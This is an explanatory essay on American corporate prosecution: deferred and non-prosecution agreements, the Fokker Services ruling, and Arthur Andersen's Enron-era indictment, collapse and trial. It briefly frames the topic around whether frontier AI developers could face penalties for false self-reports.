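# Arthur Andersen's conviction and its reversal, deferred prosecution agreements, and whether frontier AI developers could be punished for false reports

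## How American prosecutors charge a company or settle with it

Corporate prosecution is the use of criminal law against a company itself, whether or not its employees are also charged. In the United States, a federal prosecutor can take a company to trial, accept its guilty plea or make an agreement that lets it avoid a conviction. Prosecutors have made many such agreements with large companies since the early 2000s. Lawyers often trace this practice to the case of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that a jury convicted in 2002 of obstructing a federal inquiry. The firm collapsed, and almost nothing of it was left when the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005.

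Critics of the agreements say that some companies have become "too big to jail", meaning that they escape conviction because of the damage their failure would do. The complaint matters wherever the law relies on companies to report honestly on themselves, as it now does with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A penalty for a false report deters a company only if the company expects the authorities to impose it. Whether they would depends first on what American law lets prosecutors do and how much of the decision it leaves to them alone.

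### Why a company can be guilty of a crime

English lawyers once held that a corporation could not commit a crime. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that only its members could, as individuals. The Supreme Court, in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), called that doctrine "old and exploded" and set the rule for corporate criminal liability that federal courts still apply.

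The case concerned rebates on sugar shipped from New York to Detroit, for which the railroad's published rate was normally 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to refund five cents of that, because the Detroit buyer might otherwise have shipped by water. Such rebates were a crime under the Elkins Act of 1903, which also treated anything an employee did within the scope of his job as the railroad's own act. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager on six counts. The court fined the railroad $108,000, or $18,000 a count, and the manager $1,000 a count.

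The railroad's lawyers argued that a fine would punish innocent stockholders, and that no board of directors could lawfully authorise a crime, so the crime could not be the company's. The Supreme Court answered that civil law already made companies pay for the wrongs of their agents, even wrongs done against express orders, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". It added that, in practice, the laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the companies received the gain.

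This argument from necessity does not show that the stockholders deserved the fine, and concern about punishing innocent people recurs in most later disputes over corporate prosecution. In *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, Hasnas (2010) calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake, arguing that punishing one party for another's crime contradicts the central ethical values of Anglo-American criminal law. He acknowledges that federal courts have upheld the rule ever since.

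The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the guidance that federal prosecutors follow, sets out the current test for holding a company criminally liable for an employee's acts. The employee must have acted within the scope of his or her duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The company need not have gained anything. One medical laboratory company argued that the employee at fault had acted for himself, out of personal ambition, but an appeals court upheld its conviction because his advancement depended on the company doing well and staying out of trouble with the Food and Drug Administration.

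A company can also be convicted for conduct it had forbidden. An earlier version of the guidance, the Department of Justice's *Bringing Criminal Charges Against Corporations* (1999), gives the example of a purchasing agent at a single Hilton hotel who threatened a supplier with a boycott unless it paid dues to a local marketing association. His superiors had expressly told him not to, but an appeals court upheld the antitrust verdict against the hotel company.

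One employee's crime can make a company of many thousands guilty. The law therefore often permits a charge against a large company, and whether the company faces one depends mainly on the prosecutor's choice.

### The sentence and the collateral consequences

Much of that decision concerns collateral consequences, which are harms that follow from a conviction but are not part of the sentence. Suppose a court convicts a building company of fraud and fines it $10 million. A government agency that gives the company half its work then excludes it from new contracts (debarment), and the company lays off a third of its staff. The fine is the sentence, while the debarment and the layoffs are collateral consequences.

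Some of these consequences can begin with the charge, before any finding of guilt. The Department of Justice warns prosecutors that a charge may lead to suspension from government contracts or federal health programmes, and that the agency concerned makes that decision. If a company has defrauded the government, a prosecutor may not give up the agency's right to debar it as part of a deal. Because prosecutors cannot promise that a company they charge will escape these consequences, the surer way to prevent them is to avoid a conviction or a charge.

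### The outcomes open to a prosecutor

The Department of Justice has no presumption for or against charging a company. It gives prosecutors eleven factors to weigh, including the seriousness of the offence, how far up the wrongdoing went, the company's record and cooperation, and the collateral consequences of prosecution. Prosecutors can then decline the case, settle it through a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) or a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), or seek a conviction by plea or at trial.

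| Outcome | Charge in court? | Admission | Who approves | If the company breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | No | No plea | Prosecutors | Usually no terms to break |
| NPA | No | Facts, without a guilty plea | Prosecutors and the company | Prosecutors can file a charge and use the admitted facts |
| DPA | Yes, but suspended | Facts, without a guilty plea | Prosecutors and the company; a judge approves the pause before trial | Prosecutors can revive the charge and use the admitted facts |
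| Guilty plea | Yes | Guilt | A judge accepts or rejects the plea, then passes sentence | A judge can act on a breach of probation |
| Trial | Yes | None; the jury decides | After a guilty verdict, a judge passes sentence | A judge can act on a breach of probation |

The charge takes one of two forms. An indictment is a charge that a grand jury has approved, and it is an accusation, not a finding of guilt. An information is a charge that prosecutors file without a grand jury.

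A company that admits the facts without pleading guilty has little left to argue if the case ever reaches a jury, because it has signed a detailed account of its own crime. But it has not been convicted, and many of the worst collateral consequences follow from a conviction.

Companies that report themselves get better terms. The Department of Justice will not seek a guilty plea from a company that discloses its misconduct promptly, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating factors. Prosecutors are also presumed to decline to charge a company that discovers crimes in a business it is buying and reports them, generally within 180 days of the purchase. A buyer that gives the department false information loses that presumption, and prosecutors must consider whether to open a separate criminal investigation into the false statements.

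### A deferred prosecution from start to finish

The case of Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, shows the steps because a judge tried to stop the process halfway. *United States of America v. Fokker Services B.V.* (Srinivasan, 2016), the opinion of the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts the history. In 2010 Fokker told the American government that it might have broken sanctions and export laws on Iran, Sudan and Burma. No agency was investigating it then. Its internal inquiry found 1,147 illegal transactions between 2005 and 2010, which brought in about $21 million in revenue. The company fired its president, demoted or moved other employees and cooperated for four years.

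Prosecutors and the company first negotiate without a judge. The main result is a statement of facts, in which the company accepts responsibility for what its people did. The Department of Justice also wants each agreement to include the reasons for the deal, and it normally publishes the agreement on its website.

Fokker agreed to pay $21 million, carry out a new compliance policy and keep cooperating for 18 months. Most agreements last between one and three years. Some, though not Fokker's, also provide for a monitor, an outside person who checks and reports on whether the company keeps its promises. In guidance from 2023, the Department of Justice tells prosecutors to decide case by case whether to require a monitor, to consider whether the company has tested its new controls, and never to impose a monitor as a punishment.

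A court becomes involved only at this point. On June 5, 2014, prosecutors filed a one-count information against Fokker, together with the agreement and a joint request to stop the clock under the Speedy Trial Act, which requires a trial to begin within seventy days of the charge. The Act excludes any period in which prosecutors defer the case by written agreement, "with the approval of the court", so that the defendant can demonstrate good conduct. Srinivasan explains that a DPA could hardly work without this exclusion, because a company could behave for seventy days and then ignore its promises once the government had lost the power to prosecute.

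If the company keeps the terms, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge "with prejudice", meaning they cannot bring it again. If the company breaks the terms, prosecutors can revive the charge, and they usually decide whether a breach has occurred. *DPA DOA* (Bourjaily 2015), a critical history of these agreements, cites a count by the law professor Brandon Garrett in which 83 percent of the agreements made between January 2003 and January 2007 left that decision to the government alone. Others gave the company a hearing, and one, with the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, set an automatic fine. When the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen went to court over a finding of breach, the judges refused to bar prosecutors from filing charges.

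### What a judge may review

Fokker's trial judge thought the deal was too lenient because prosecutors had charged no individuals and had not asked for a monitor, and because the payment was no more than the company's revenue from the illegal sales. In February 2015 he refused to pause the speedy-trial deadline, the first such refusal by any federal court. He wrote that approving the agreement would "promote disrespect for the law". Prosecutors and Fokker both appealed, which left nobody to defend the ruling, so the appeals court appointed an outside lawyer to do it.

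He lost. Srinivasan reasoned that the Constitution lets the executive branch choose whom to charge and with what, and that judges should read statutes with that in mind. They had already done so with two similar phrases. Prosecutors need "leave of court" to drop a charge, but that rule exists mainly to protect defendants from prosecutors who file and drop charges repeatedly. Judges must also ask whether an antitrust settlement is "in the public interest", but they may not reject one because they would have preferred a tougher one. The "approval of the court" in the Speedy Trial Act is just as narrow. A judge may check that the agreement is meant to let the company demonstrate good conduct, and not to evade the trial deadline. The opinion left open whether a judge could also refuse an agreement with illegal or unethical terms. A judge may not refuse an agreement for being too lenient, and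 does not supervise the company afterwards.

The appointed lawyer's best argument was that a judge can reject a plea agreement and so should be able to reject a DPA. Srinivasan answered that a judge's power over pleas comes from the power to sentence, and that a DPA leads to no conviction and no sentence. This is a convincing reading of the statute, but it is less satisfying as policy. The deal was meant to avoid a conviction, and by doing so it also escaped a judge's scrutiny, even though Fokker had agreed to pay millions and change how it ran its business, terms that look much like a corporate sentence.

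The trial court dismissed the charge with prejudice on June 10, 2016, according to *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.* (2016), a note by Clifford Chance, the law firm that argued Fokker's appeal. Any tighter control would probably have to come from Congress. Judge Pooler of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has written that it is time for Congress to revisit both kinds of agreement. Bourjaily wants Congress to abolish them for companies, starting by repealing the exclusion in the Speedy Trial Act. That change alone would not be enough, because an NPA involves no charge and so does not start the Act's clock. Prosecutors who lost the use of DPAs could turn to NPAs, which no judge sees.

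### Settlements before Andersen

Congress was not thinking of companies when it wrote the exclusion in 1974. Deferred prosecution began with minor offenders, especially juveniles. Prosecutors filed a charge, suspended it for what amounted to a period of probation, and dropped it if the defendant stayed out of trouble. The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to encourage such programmes.

Agreements with companies came later. Bourjaily identifies a 1992 settlement with Salomon Brothers, an investment bank under investigation over its dealings in US Treasury securities, as their probable ancestor. The Department of Justice agreed not to file criminal charges. In return, the bank paid significant fines, cooperated fully, gave up the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice for the investigation, and agreed to internal reforms. This was in substance an NPA, ten years before Andersen's trial.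 Such deals stayed rare, and Garrett knew of only fourteen from before 2001.

The concern about collateral consequences is also older than Andersen's collapse. In June 1999 Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, sent federal prosecutors the Department of Justice's first general guidance on charging companies. The seventh of its eight factors was collateral consequences, including "disproportionate harm to shareholders and employees not proven personally culpable". Holder did not treat that harm as a bar to prosecution, since virtually every conviction of a person or a company hurts innocent people. He wrote that the harm should count for less where the crime was widespread or top managers knew of it, and that where top managers knew, debarment might be "a direct and entirely appropriate consequence". The guidance was advisory, and prosecutors did not have to record how they had weighed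 the factors.

The memorandum offered no developed alternative to charging. Holder allowed NPAs when prosecutors needed a company's timely cooperation and could not get it by other means, and he did not mention deferred prosecution. The department's current guidance keeps much of his wording on collateral consequences and adds that an NPA or a DPA may be appropriate where the harm to innocent people would be significant. The prosecutors who took up the Andersen case in 2002 had only the 1999 version, so they had to consider the harm to the firm's employees but decide for themselves how to respond to it.

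## The indictment and collapse of Arthur Andersen, 2001–2002

Arthur Andersen was one of the "Big Five" accounting firms that audited most of America's largest companies. Public companies, whose shares anyone can buy, need an outside auditor to certify their accounts. Andersen had about 2,400 of them as clients, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2003). The firm had 28,000 partners and employees in the United States and worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion a year.

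One client was Enron, a Houston energy company that paid Andersen as much as $1 million a week. Enron used off-the-books partnerships to inflate its profits and hide debt, and Andersen approved the accounts while also earning consulting fees. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron as the government was starting to investigate. They did not charge it over the audits themselves.

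### From the first inquiry to the verdict

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. The next day the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, opened an inquiry and wrote to Enron for information. Enron told its auditors about the inquiry on October 19.

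According to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), a law professor's defence of the prosecution, senior Andersen partners held an emergency call on October 20 and concluded that the auditors should gather documents to help Enron respond. On October 23 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, called an urgent meeting, and his staff began shredding documents. They continued until the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents, on November 8. The next day Duncan's secretary e-mailed colleagues telling them to stop, because the SEC had "officially served" the firm.

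Enron filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen reported the shredding to the SEC and the Department of Justice on January 4, 2002, announced it publicly on January 10 and dismissed Duncan within the week. A grand jury in Houston approved an indictment on March 7, and prosecutors unsealed it on March 14. The trial began in May and lasted six weeks. On June 15 the jury found Andersen guilty, and the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by August 31.

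The single count relied on section 1512 of the federal criminal code, which made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade another person to destroy documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. Prosecutors had to prove what Andersen's people intended when they had the papers destroyed, but not that Enron's accounts were false. The conviction was later reversed because of the judge's instructions to the jury on intent.

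In the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002) announcing the indictment, Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson gave the maximum sentence as a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The court could also have fined the firm up to twice any gain or damage from the crime, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Jurors convict Andersen firm of obstruction* (2002). The $500,000 fine was about half of what Enron alone had paid Andersen in a peak week. By April 18, before the trial began, Andersen had lost at least $600 million in audit revenue, 1,200 times that fine, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Settlement Talks With Andersen Fail*. Almost all of the harm to the firm came as collateral consequences, and much of it came before any finding of guilt.

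### Why prosecutors charged the firm

Thompson told reporters that prosecutors had considered the seriousness of the offence, the firm's history of wrongdoing, how widespread the wrongdoing was and the need to deter others. He would not discuss how these factors applied to Andersen. Brickey makes the argument he left out, which mostly concerns the firm's record.

In June 2001, four months before the shredding, Andersen settled a civil suit in which the SEC accused it of fraud in its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company. The SEC found that between 1992 and 1997 the firm had knowingly or recklessly issued false and misleading audit reports. Waste Management had to correct its past earnings by $1.43 billion, the largest restatement in the SEC's history. Without admitting wrongdoing, Andersen paid $7 million and accepted a permanent injunction, a court order not to break the securities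 laws. In the government's view, this order gave Andersen a motive for the shredding. If the SEC found that the firm had helped Enron mislead investors, Andersen could be in breach of the injunction and face much heavier penalties.

The firm had also shown little sign of taking the Waste Management case seriously. The SEC suspended four Andersen partners over the case, but by the time the penalties became public, the firm had promoted one of the four, Robert Kutsenda, to manage risk worldwide. In that job he wrote the policy on keeping and destroying client documents that Andersen later cited to defend the shredding.

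Andersen had also been in trouble over its work for clients other than Waste Management. In May 2001 the SEC brought a fraud suit against former executives of Sunbeam and the Andersen partner who had led its audit. Andersen had just paid $110 million to settle a shareholders' suit over the same accounts. It had also received a DPA in 1996, when it paid $10.3 million to settle federal fraud charges over its work for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company that had gone bankrupt. The acting US Attorney agreed to defer prosecution partly to spare innocent employees and partly because he saw no evidence that the wrongdoing was firm-wide. Andersen did not have to acknowledge any fault, although its staff had destroyed documents in that case too. This history made Andersen a poor candidate for another lenient settlement.

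The scale of the destruction was harder to establish. Prosecutors alleged that staff in Houston had shredded tons of paper, working overtime where necessary, and that the effort had spread to Portland, Chicago and London. *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), a collection of course materials by two law professors, reprints the rebuttal that Andersen published the day after the indictment. In it, the firm's lawyers said that most of the destruction had taken place in a single week, and that Andersen still had about 1,500 boxes of the Enron team's desk files, or some three million sheets, and had recovered thousands of deleted e-mails from backup tapes. They said that one Portland employee had deleted e-mails after a voicemail from Houston, but that the Portland partners had told their team to ignore the message. Staff in Chicago, they said, had started discarding papers before the SEC wrote to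 Enron, after an Andersen lawyer reminded them of the document policy.

Morrison (2004), a retired accountant who began her career at Andersen, also defends the firm. She writes that the staff destroyed duplicates of old memos, old magazines and requests for charitable contributions, and that prosecutors admitted in court that they had not reviewed Andersen's audit working papers.

These replies weaken the claim of a coordinated campaign across the whole firm, but they do not explain the hurry in Houston. Kutsenda's policy listed SEC investigations as a reason to keep working papers longer than usual, and it forbade staff to alter or delete files in such cases. Andersen could answer that it had kept its working papers and destroyed only drafts, notes and e-mails. But an urgent meeting to clear out files, six days after the SEC had written to the client, is difficult to present as routine,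 and Duncan himself pleaded guilty to obstruction in April.

Andersen also argued that prosecutors should not blame the entire firm for what a few people in one office had done. Brickey answers that the Houston office was not a separate legal entity, so the government could charge the whole partnership or no organisation at all. Under the rule the Supreme Court set in 1909, Duncan's acts were enough to make the firm liable. She is right about the law, but prosecutors could still have charged only Duncan and his colleagues. They charged the firm mainly because of its record.

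Reporters at the news conference asked Thompson whether destroying the firm would be an appropriate consequence. He replied that serious charges have serious consequences. Speaking generally, he added that it would be unfortunate for the justice system if any person or entity "could say that he or she or it was too big or too important" to be indicted. Another reporter asked whether prosecutors had considered the effect on financial markets if some 2,300 public companies lost their auditor. Thompson said only that they had considered "a number of factors". He did not indicate how much weight they had given to the collateral consequences.

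### The guilty plea that failed in March

Prosecutors had first offered Andersen the chance to plead guilty. On March 13 Richard Favretto, a lawyer for the firm, wrote to Michael Chertoff, head of the Justice Department's criminal division, complaining that prosecutors wanted a decision by nine o'clock the next morning. The Los Angeles Times article *Auditor Balks at Guilty Plea in Enron Case* reported that department sources denied there was a deadline. The grand jury had already approved the indictment on March 7, and it was under seal.

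A guilty plea was especially dangerous for an auditor because it would count as a conviction. SEC rules barred a firm with a felony conviction from practising before the commission, and so from signing the audits of public companies. The SEC could waive the disqualification, and its officials pointed out that a plea deal might include a waiver. But the SEC gave Andersen no assurance of one, and it had censured the firm only the year before. Brickey describes three-way talks in which the SEC sought $500 million from Andersen. The Department of Justice's deadline for a plea passed before the firm and the SEC had reached terms.

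Without the waiver, Andersen had to choose between a guilty plea, which made conviction certain and might close its public audit business, and a trial that it could win. Refusing to plead guilty was therefore reasonable. The waiver was the most important term of the deal, but the Department of Justice could not grant it.

Favretto proposed a DPA instead. Andersen would accept a monitor, dismiss everyone responsible for the shredding and carry out reforms drawn up by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The SEC would direct its own penalty at the Houston office. Favretto warned that a prosecution could destroy the firm and take away the livelihoods of many of its 28,000 people, more than 99 percent of whom had no involvement in the events. A prosecution would also disrupt 2,300 audit clients, or 17 percent of all public companies, and leave only four large accounting firms.

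He wrote that his proposal was "squarely consistent" with Holder's 1999 guidance. This was an overstatement because the guidance did not mention deferred prosecution. Holder, who had left office by then, told the Los Angeles Times that "there are human consequences here" and that a corporate indictment does not usually make a company disappear. Prosecutors unsealed the charge the next day.

### The deferred prosecution that failed in April

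Within a month, prosecutors were willing to discuss the kind of agreement they had turned down in March. Andersen's legal position had weakened because Duncan had pleaded guilty on April 9 and promised to cooperate, which undermined the firm's claim that nobody had meant to obstruct an investigation. But the government also stood to gain from a settlement, since Andersen could help it understand Enron's complicated finances.

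CBS News reported in *Andersen Balks At Plea Deal* that the government would defer prosecution for up to three years if Andersen cooperated with the Enron investigation, committed no further offences and publicly admitted that it knew its employees were wrongfully destroying documents. Without a conviction, the SEC's disqualification would not have applied.

The talks collapsed on April 18. A person familiar with them told CBS News that the two sides could not agree on the wording of the admission and that Andersen considered three years too long. Rusty Hardin, the firm's trial lawyer, denied that those two issues had ended the talks but would not say what had. Brickey, who draws on a wider range of press reports, also considers those two issues the main obstacles.

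The wording mattered because regulators and plaintiffs could use it against Andersen. Officials at the firm worried that state regulators would revoke its licences if it did not win its criminal case outright. Enron's shareholders and creditors were suing for their losses, and an admission that the firm itself had known of wrongdoing would probably have strengthened their cases. Andersen wanted to settle those claims along with the criminal case, but the civil talks broke off on April 17. David Ruder, a former chairman of the SEC, suspected that the criminal settlement had failed because Andersen was trying to resolve everything at once, including the SEC's investigation.

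Andersen's partners were also divided. Its leaders hoped to save a smaller firm that would concentrate on audits. Many other partners preferred an orderly break-up that would leave them free to join competitors, according to Allan Koltin, a consultant arranging such moves, who was interviewed in the Los Angeles Times article *Andersen Is Closer to Settlement, Sources Say*. Three years of supervision by prosecutors had little appeal for those partners.

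On April 24, Andersen made one more offer. It would acknowledge that employees should not have destroyed the documents and would accept a form of probation, but it would not plead guilty. Fox News quoted Hardin saying that prosecutors "rejected it out of hand". Brickey reports that the firm wanted to admit wrongdoing by some employees without accepting responsibility as a firm.

Hardin later said that Andersen would have agreed "in a New York second" to the sort of deal the investment bank Merrill Lynch reached in 2003 over its own dealings with Enron. Brickey finds this hard to believe, because Merrill had to accept responsibility for any crimes by its employees, the concession Andersen had resisted. Her criticism is fair about April, but it is less fair to blame Andersen's stubbornness for the failure in March, when the firm could not know whether a guilty plea would put it out of business.

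### What destroyed the firm

Andersen's lawyers had said that an indictment would be a death sentence, and the firm collapsed within six months of being indicted. But it was already losing clients, facing enormous lawsuits and looking for a buyer when it was indicted. The Enron scandal, the indictment, the conviction and the SEC's disqualification rule could each have contributed to the collapse, and the timing of the losses helps to separate their effects.

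The scandal alone did serious damage. Beltran (2002), in *DOJ indicts Andersen*, lists Merck, FedEx and Freddie Mac among the clients that had left by the day the indictment became public. The day before, the rival firms Deloitte and Ernst & Young had abandoned merger talks, citing Andersen's potential liability from Enron litigation. Andersen had offered $750 million to settle claims and was considering bankruptcy. The threat of prosecution was public by then and may also have influenced some of these decisions.

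Researchers have also used event studies to look for the scandal's effect on the share prices of Andersen's other clients. These studies measure how far a share price moves around a piece of news beyond what the overall market's movement would predict. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, studied the three days after Andersen disclosed the shredding in January. Its clients' shares fell by about 2 percent, and those of companies audited from Houston by about 4 percent, according to a Vanderbilt University press release, *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lost confidence in Andersen's audits.

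The 284 clients lost an average of $37.1 million each, or more than $10 billion in total. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, instead attribute the difference between Andersen's clients and those of its rivals to a sharp fall in oil prices over the same few days and to the different mix of industries among Andersen's clients. This is a strong objection, because a fall in oil prices would be expected to hurt companies with a Houston auditor the most. They also examined two other Enron-related events and found little sign of damage to Andersen's reputation in the clients' share prices.

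Asthana, Balsam and Krishnan (2007), however, found in *Audit Firm Reputation, Auditor Switches, And Client Stock Price Reactions* that clients' shares rose when they announced they were leaving Andersen, and rose more for clients that had lost more earlier. Investors may have valued a more trusted auditor, or may have been relieved to know who would sign the next accounts. The dispute over the January prices remains open. Even if Chaney and Philipich are right, a 2 percent fall in clients' shares does not show that Andersen was bound to fail.

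The evidence that the indictment caused the collapse is stronger. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that about 95 percent of the Andersen clients in his sample did not change auditors until after the indictment. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, found that clients' share prices also fell when news of the indictment came out.

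The SEC had tried to prevent clients from leaving Andersen all at once. On March 14 the SEC (2002) announced that it would keep accepting Andersen's audits, after the firm had given assurances about their quality. Companies that could not obtain an audit from Andersen, or did not want one, could file unaudited accounts and generally had 60 days to amend them. The commission's chairman, Harvey Pitt, predicted in the SEC's *Pitt Statement on Andersen Indictment* (2002) that any effects would be "temporary", but they were not. By April 12 Andersen had lost about 200 public audit clients since December, and the rate was increasing. By April 18 it had lost more than 10 percent of its 2,300 public audit clients, including News Corp., Fox and ten other companies that left that day.

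These figures are consistent with Barton's, allowing for the difference between a sample and a full count. Five percent of 2,300 is 115 clients, so about as many left in the five weeks after the indictment as in the three and a half months before it, which is roughly triple the weekly rate. The audit calendar may explain part of the increase. In mid-March many companies were still waiting for Andersen to finish auditing their 2001 accounts, as Pitt noted, and changing auditors partway through would have been awkward even for a client that had already decided to leave.

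The number of departures also understates the early damage. Barton found that companies with more press coverage, analysts and institutional shareholders left sooner. Koltin estimated in mid-April that Andersen had lost about a third of its $4.5 billion in US revenue, although only about a tenth of its public audit clients had left. By then its ties with 83 overseas partnerships had broken down, and competitors were negotiating to take over its tax and audit practices.

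Part of the harm that followed the indictment came from the SEC's rule on convicted auditors. A company choosing an auditor in April for its 2002 accounts had to consider that a jury might convict Andersen within weeks, and that the firm might then be unable to finish the work. The Los Angeles Times noted at the time that dozens of other large corporations had survived indictments or guilty pleas. The charge was so destructive to Andersen because a conviction threatened its right to audit, which was its main business.

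The conviction came too late to have caused most of this, but it did take away the many clients Andersen still had. *An Examination of Auditor Choice using Evidence from Andersen's Demise* describes companies that dismissed Andersen soon after Enron's bankruptcy, but also many that stayed until its audit practice closed. On the day of the verdict, the SEC (2002) said that Andersen had agreed to stop practising before it by August 31. In a statement published in Accountancy Age's *Andersen admits end of audit practice* (2002), the firm explained that the conviction would be grounds for automatic suspension "if entered", meaning once the judge had formally recorded it. Andersen withdrew before that could happen, and it also planned to surrender its state licences.

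No public client could keep Andersen as its auditor after August, but GAO traced only 1,085 companies that moved from Andersen to a new auditor between October 2001 and December 2002. That was fewer than half of the 2,400 it had counted at the time of the indictment. The others must have been missing from its data or have stopped needing a public audit. Of the companies it traced, 87 percent went to one of the four remaining large firms, so the prosecution left the audit market more concentrated, as Favretto had warned.

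Later in June, the SEC accused WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose 2001 accounts Andersen had audited, of overstating its income by more than $3.8 billion. Kurt Eichenwald, who covered Enron for the New York Times, later argued that this scandal would probably have brought Andersen down even if prosecutors had spared it. It came too late to explain the firm's actual collapse, because Andersen had already agreed to stop auditing public companies. But it weakens the claim that a DPA in April would have saved the firm. Within about two months of signing one, Andersen would have faced a second enormous set of claims, with the criminal charge still pending and far fewer clients to pay for its defence.

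The evidence suggests that Andersen probably could not have survived at its former size after Enron and the resulting lawsuits. It might have lasted as a smaller audit firm, at least until the WorldCom scandal. The indictment, together with the SEC's rule, made even that unlikely, and the conviction made it impossible.

### What became of the 28,000 employees

Reports of how many people Andersen employed and lost differ widely because they count different groups at different times. The figure of 28,000 covers partners and employees in the United States. The figure of 85,000, from the Los Angeles Times article *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting*, covers the worldwide network, most of which belonged to separate partnerships that American prosecutors had not charged.

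When the public audit practice closed at the end of August 2002, fewer than 3,000 of the 28,000 remained, according to Brickey. Hardin expected that by sentencing in October the firm would have at most several hundred people and only 16 of its 1,700 US partners. Some accounts say that Andersen lost two-thirds of its American staff, which would leave more than 9,000. That figure can only be right for earlier in the summer. About 200 people were left when the Supreme Court ruled in 2005.

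Many of the accountants who left as the staff fell from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000 moved with their offices or clients to other firms. KPMG, Ernst & Young, Deloitte and Grant Thornton took over large parts of the American business, and a new consulting firm, Protiviti, hired more than 700 people from Andersen's internal audit and risk practice. The fall in staff is therefore only an upper limit on the job losses that followed the prosecution, and it doesn't show how many people spent months without work or had to accept lower pay. The few people who stayed collected unpaid fees, negotiated the end of office leases and defended the firm in dozens of civil cases, which former partners also had to worry about. Meanwhile, the firm's lawyers prepared to appeal the conviction.

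## The trial and the Supreme Court's reversal in 2005

Andersen's lawyers appealed mainly on the ground that the trial judge had given the jury the wrong definition of the crime. Prosecutors had charged the firm under Section 1512(b), a law against witness tampering. The version in force in 2001 opened with the word "knowingly" and then listed the forbidden methods: intimidation or force, threats, misleading conduct and "corruptly" persuading another person. The offender had to intend that the other person would withhold documents from an official proceeding, or destroy them to keep them out of it. The proceeding did not have to be under way, or even about to begin.

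Clement, Wray and Collery explain in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the government's argument against Supreme Court review, that the original 1982 law covered only coercion and deception. Congress added corrupt persuasion in 1988 to cover people who asked a witness, without threats or lies, to keep quiet or get rid of evidence. Oddly, someone who shredded his own papers before any proceeding began still did not break this section, although someone who persuaded a colleague to shred them could. Prosecutors therefore had to show that at least one person at Andersen had corruptly persuaded another.

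Threatening a witness is plainly wrong, but persuasion is usually harmless. Courts had to use the word "corruptly" to distinguish criminal persuasion from ordinary persuasion, and Congress had not defined the word for this section.

### What the jury heard

Andersen's document policy required staff to keep one central file with the information that supported the audit and to discard the rest, including drafts and handwritten notes. It also forbade them to destroy anything related to threatened litigation. Prosecutors did not claim that the policy was illegal. They argued that the Enron team had long ignored it and then used it as "a code to shred", in the words of the first appeal ruling, *United States of America versus Arthur Andersen, LLP* (Higginbotham, 2004).

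Much of the evidence concerned Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer in Chicago who began working on Enron in late September 2001. In her notes of a meeting on October 9, she described an SEC investigation as "highly probable". She also saw a risk that the SEC would accuse Andersen of breaking the order the firm had accepted in the Waste Management case. On October 12 she entered Enron in the firm's computer system as a government or regulatory investigation. Minutes later she e-mailed Michael Odom, a partner in Houston, suggesting that he remind the Enron team of the document policy. She repeated the advice on the emergency call of October 20.

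Odom had already raised the subject on October 10, at a training session for 89 employees, ten of them from the Enron team. He told them that if someone sued the day after they destroyed papers under the normal policy, "that's great", because anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable". Andersen said the talk had nothing to do with Enron. The remark was also about litigation, and the judge told the jury that a private lawsuit did not count as an official proceeding. The talk showed how one partner thought about the policy, but it was weak evidence of a plan to obstruct the SEC.

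Duncan gave the most direct testimony. He said he had told his staff on October 23 to follow the policy because of Enron's losses, the news reports, the lawsuits and the SEC's inquiry. *Death of an Accountant* (Landsman, 2003), a law professor's study of the trial, reports how much the Houston office then shredded. The office had never before shredded more than 900 pounds of paper in a day. It shredded 925 pounds on October 24, 2,380 the next day and 520 the day after. Staff deleted e-mails at three times the normal rate. David Stulb, an Andersen investigator, described Duncan picking up a document marked "smoking gun" and starting to destroy it, saying "we don't need this".

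The defence argued that the Houston staff were tidying neglected files before their superiors arrived from Chicago. Its lawyers showed the jury 21 boxes of papers that Duncan had kept, and pointed out that most documents existed in several copies. Members of the firm's accounting standards group testified that they had deleted e-mails without meaning to hide anything. Several accountants added that it was the lawyers' job to tell them when an investigation was likely and what they had to keep. Landsman observes that this argument helped the accountants but drew attention to Temple, who had invoked her right not to testify.

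Duncan was a difficult witness for both sides. He had denied any crime until he made a plea deal that protected him from other charges over Enron and gave him a chance of avoiding prison. The firm had publicly blamed him, but much of his testimony supported it, so Hardin, for the defence, did not try to destroy his credibility. Over three days of cross-examination, he suggested that Duncan was innocent and had been wrong to plead guilty.

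### The deadlock and the verdict

According to Landsman, the jurors split six to six in their first vote. After seven days they were nine to three for conviction and told Judge Melinda Harmon that they could not agree. She gave them an "Allen charge", a standard instruction that urges a divided jury to keep trying to reach a verdict.

The next day the jurors asked whether they all had to blame the same person or whether one juror could choose "Agent A" and another "Agent B", as Fox News' *Jury Sends Flurry of Questions to Judge in Andersen Deliberations* reported. Harmon ruled that they could choose different people, provided they all believed that someone at Andersen was guilty. The jurors convicted the firm three days after reporting the deadlock.

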